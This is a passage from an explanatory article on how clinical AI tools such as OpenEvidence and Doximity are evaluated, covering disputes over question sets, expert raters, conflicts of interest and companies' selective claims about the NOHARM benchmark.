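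To find out whether the questions or the raters matter more, a researcher could collect fresh answers to both sets of questions and have both panels judge them all the same way. Half of this is already possible, because Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings. The NYU team has published its scoring guide and some sample questions.

Neither result shows which tool is better for patients. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Gilles Frydman, who founded an early online patient community, said that research is a distraction at best if it doesn't connect directly with patient care.

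### Who profits from the choice of experts

Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. It says the researchers asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team had followed the disclosure rules and stood by its results. In the preprint, he disclosed consulting for Google, whose model the clinicians judged best, and owning shares in three other companies.

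Feng and colleagues' statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. This protects the analysis from bias but doesn't remove OpenEvidence's influence on where the questions came from and who received the survey.

Goldman advises considering experts' interests, and a result deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of the people who report it. Several members of the NOHARM team consult for Google, yet they found that specialised tools beat Google's general models. This is a reason to give their result somewhat more weight than either of the other two, although the NOHARM cases were requests for specialist advice, which differ from a doctor's everyday questions.

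Companies have been less careful with the NOHARM results. Mullie (2026), Doximity's head of medical AI, claims a win for the company in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. AMBOSS (2026), which sells a competing tool, says its own product surpassed every other clinical AI in the test, including Doximity's. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools. OpenEvidence told readers in a press release to take the study's benchmarks "with a grain of salt", but TechTarget later reported that the company was citing a NOHARM score in favour of its new model.

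Doximity also supplies accounts that MedArena uses to verify clinicians, so it can influence who gets to judge AI models. OpenEvidence has similar influence because outside researchers can study its users' questions only if it shares them.

Mercor and Scale AI earn more if developers believe they need specialists, while Arena earns more if developers believe public votes are enough. These incentives don't make the companies' evidence wrong, but a hospital that relies on any of their rankings should find out who chose the questions and who paid the raters, since a company can influence both without tampering with the scores.
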